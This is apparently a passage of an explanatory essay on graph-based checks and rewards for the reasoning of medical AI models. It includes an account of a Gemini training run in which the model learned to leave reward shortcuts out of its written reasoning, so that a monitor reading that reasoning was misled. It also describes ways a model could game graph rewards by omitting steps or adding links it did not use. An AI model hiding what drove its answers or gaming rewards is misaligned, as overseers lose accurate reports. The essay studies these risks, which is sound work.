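Alternatively, the model may have followed its graph but read "+" and "×" in the usual way. A correct graph would then lead to the original answer, which would explain why 42% is so close to 44%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could edit the graph and check whether the stated answer changes as ordinary arithmetic predicts. Either way, an auditor can easily run the graph, ask the model for its own answer, and compare the two. A mismatch shows that something is wrong.

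### Why diagnosis is harder to execute than arithmetic

A program can run a graph only if each step is an operation with a definite result, as in arithmetic, computer code, database queries and logic puzzles with stated rules. Parts of medicine also qualify, such as calculating a dose from a patient's weight. Senatorov and colleagues say their method suits tasks of this kind and may not suit open-ended or qualitative reasoning.

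A step like "the rash points to lupus" requires someone to judge how strongly the rash suggests lupus, whether it is the right type and whether another disease explains it better, so it is not an operation of this kind. In the odds calculation, the model supplied all of the medical judgment as numbers, and the program multiplied them.

Fixed scoring systems remove some of this freedom. In 2019, European and American rheumatologists published criteria for classifying lupus, mainly for research. The criteria give 2 points for fever, 6 for joint involvement and 6 for one type of lupus rash. To be classified as having lupus, a patient needs a positive antibody test and at least 10 points. A program could add up the points, and the model couldn't adjust the weights to suit the doctor's note. But the criteria exclude any finding that has a more likely explanation than lupus, so the model still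 has to judge whether Lyme disease better explains the joint pain before counting it. That judgment is a large part of the diagnosis.

An executed graph could still help a medical auditor by separating the calculation from the judgments that go into it. The auditor would then need to check only those judgments against the patient's record, medical knowledge and the model's behavior without the note.

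### Rewards for matching a reference graph

When a model's reasoning can't be executed, developers can still reward the model for writing reasoning that matches a reference. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation for each question, and the researchers kept only the explanations that reached the right answer. Three other models extracted links between medical concepts from these, and the researchers kept each link that at least two models found. Software then traced back from the diagnosis to find the links that lead to it, and removed any direct link that a longer route made redundant. The researchers call the result a *Critical Evidence Graph*.

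During training, a language model extracts a graph from each new trace, and software compares it with the reference in three ways:

- *Node coverage* takes each concept in the reference, finds the most similar concept in the trace and averages the similarities.
- *Structural correctness* is the share of the reference links that appear in the trace.
- *Chain completeness* is the share of the reference links that appear in the trace and belong to its largest connected group of such links.

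The reward is a weighted sum of the three scores, plus points for the right answer and format. Suppose the reference for the lupus case has four links:

1. Rash after sun exposure, sign of, lupus
2. Joint pain, sign of, lupus
3. No tick exposure, argues against, Lyme disease
4. Lyme disease, alternative to, lupus

The lupus trace mentions all five concepts, so its node coverage is 1. It contains two of the four links, those about the rash and tick exposure, so its structural correctness is 0.5. These two links share no concept, so the largest connected group has one link and chain completeness is 0.25. If the model also wrote that Lyme disease is an alternative to lupus, that link would join the other two, and structural correctness and chain completeness would both rise to 0.75.

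All three scores give credit for what the trace includes, but none deducts points for false additions. For example, the model would lose no points for adding that a patient who remembers no tick bite cannot have Lyme disease. The reference is also one model's successful argument, so sound reasoning that reached a lupus diagnosis differently would score badly. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed reference could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

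The method improved accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, the reward stage raised average accuracy from 53.2% to 56.9% on three question sets similar to the training questions, and from 61.9% to 64.5% on three others. (These averages are calculated from the scores on each set. The published averages for the first group are higher and don't match the individual scores.) Most of the gain over the original model came from the earlier stage, in which the model trained on text written from the larger graphs.

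Three language models also rated the written reasoning for correct answers, giving MedCEG an overall score of 8.64 and the best competing model 7.89. Human experts' scores were within half a point of the language models' scores 73.6% of the time. One of the rating criteria was "Evidence Faithfulness", but a rater who only reads the text can't tell which evidence the model relied on. AlphaMed-8B, which its developers rewarded only for outcomes, had the same accuracy as MedCEG on one set of exam questions but scored 0.98 for logical coherence. Models can therefore be equally accurate with very different written reasoning, so a better-written argument is weak evidence about how a model gets its answers.

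*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewards the shape of a graph without comparing its content with a reference. The model writes each step with a list of the steps it depends on. One of several rewards is the share of steps that have a path to the answer. In the lupus trace, only step 2 has no such path, so the score is 5/6 (0.83). The model could raise the score to 1 by omitting step 2, or by listing step 2 as a reason for step 4 whether or not it was one.

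To keep models from earning these rewards with neat graphs and wrong answers, the researchers give a bonus for a well-shaped graph only when the answer is right. A model that answers "lupus" because of the doctor's note, and then draws a tidy graph, would still receive the full bonus if lupus is correct.

### How training can make written reasoning less informative

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

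Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have indicated that the behavior was improving when it was getting worse.

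This was one small run of a model Google did not release. But in a comparable run, when the reasoning was not visible during grading, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Like this penalty, graph rewards score what the model wrote, whether or not it influenced the answer. How far the lesson applies depends on the reward. MedCEG's scores don't penalize a trace for mentioning the doctor's note, so they create little direct incentive to hide it. But they do reward adding links from the reference, even if those links had no effect on the model's answer. The model is therefore more likely to write a complete textbook argument for a diagnosis it reached another way than to hide the note.

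The rewards in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* are closer to Google's penalty because they lower the score for steps that don't lead to the answer. A model that considers Lyme disease and then drops it scores higher if it leaves that step out. It might learn to consider fewer dead ends, which would be an improvement, or it might only learn not to write them down.

Either kind of reward also weakens later audits. If a developer has trained a model to match reference graphs, a close match between the model's paths and similar graphs is partly a result of that training, so an auditor learns less from it. The auditor should at least ask which graphs the developer used in training.

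No published experiment appears to test directly whether graph rewards make a model more likely to leave out an influence such as the doctor's note. Related training experiments give mixed results. In Senatorov and colleagues' experiments, graph rewards made stated answers follow edited graphs more often on three of four sets. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to follow edited structures, and its strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 73% on the grading task. On a fact-checking task, strong faithfulness went from 31% to 29%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and consistency from 72% to 93%. Liu, Zhang and Lei used a reward based on semantic support, and it barely changed their unfaithfulness score.

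A developer could test the effect of graph rewards by training two copies of a model on the same medical questions, rewarding both for right answers but only one for also matching a reference graph. The developer would then add a doctor's note suggesting a wrong diagnosis to new questions. If both copies switched to that diagnosis equally often, but the copy trained with graph rewards mentioned the note less, those rewards would have had the same kind of effect as Google's penalty. The developer should also compare how well each copy uses true medical links to argue for the wrong diagnosis, because a model could keep mentioning the note while getting better at arguing for whatever the doctor suggested.
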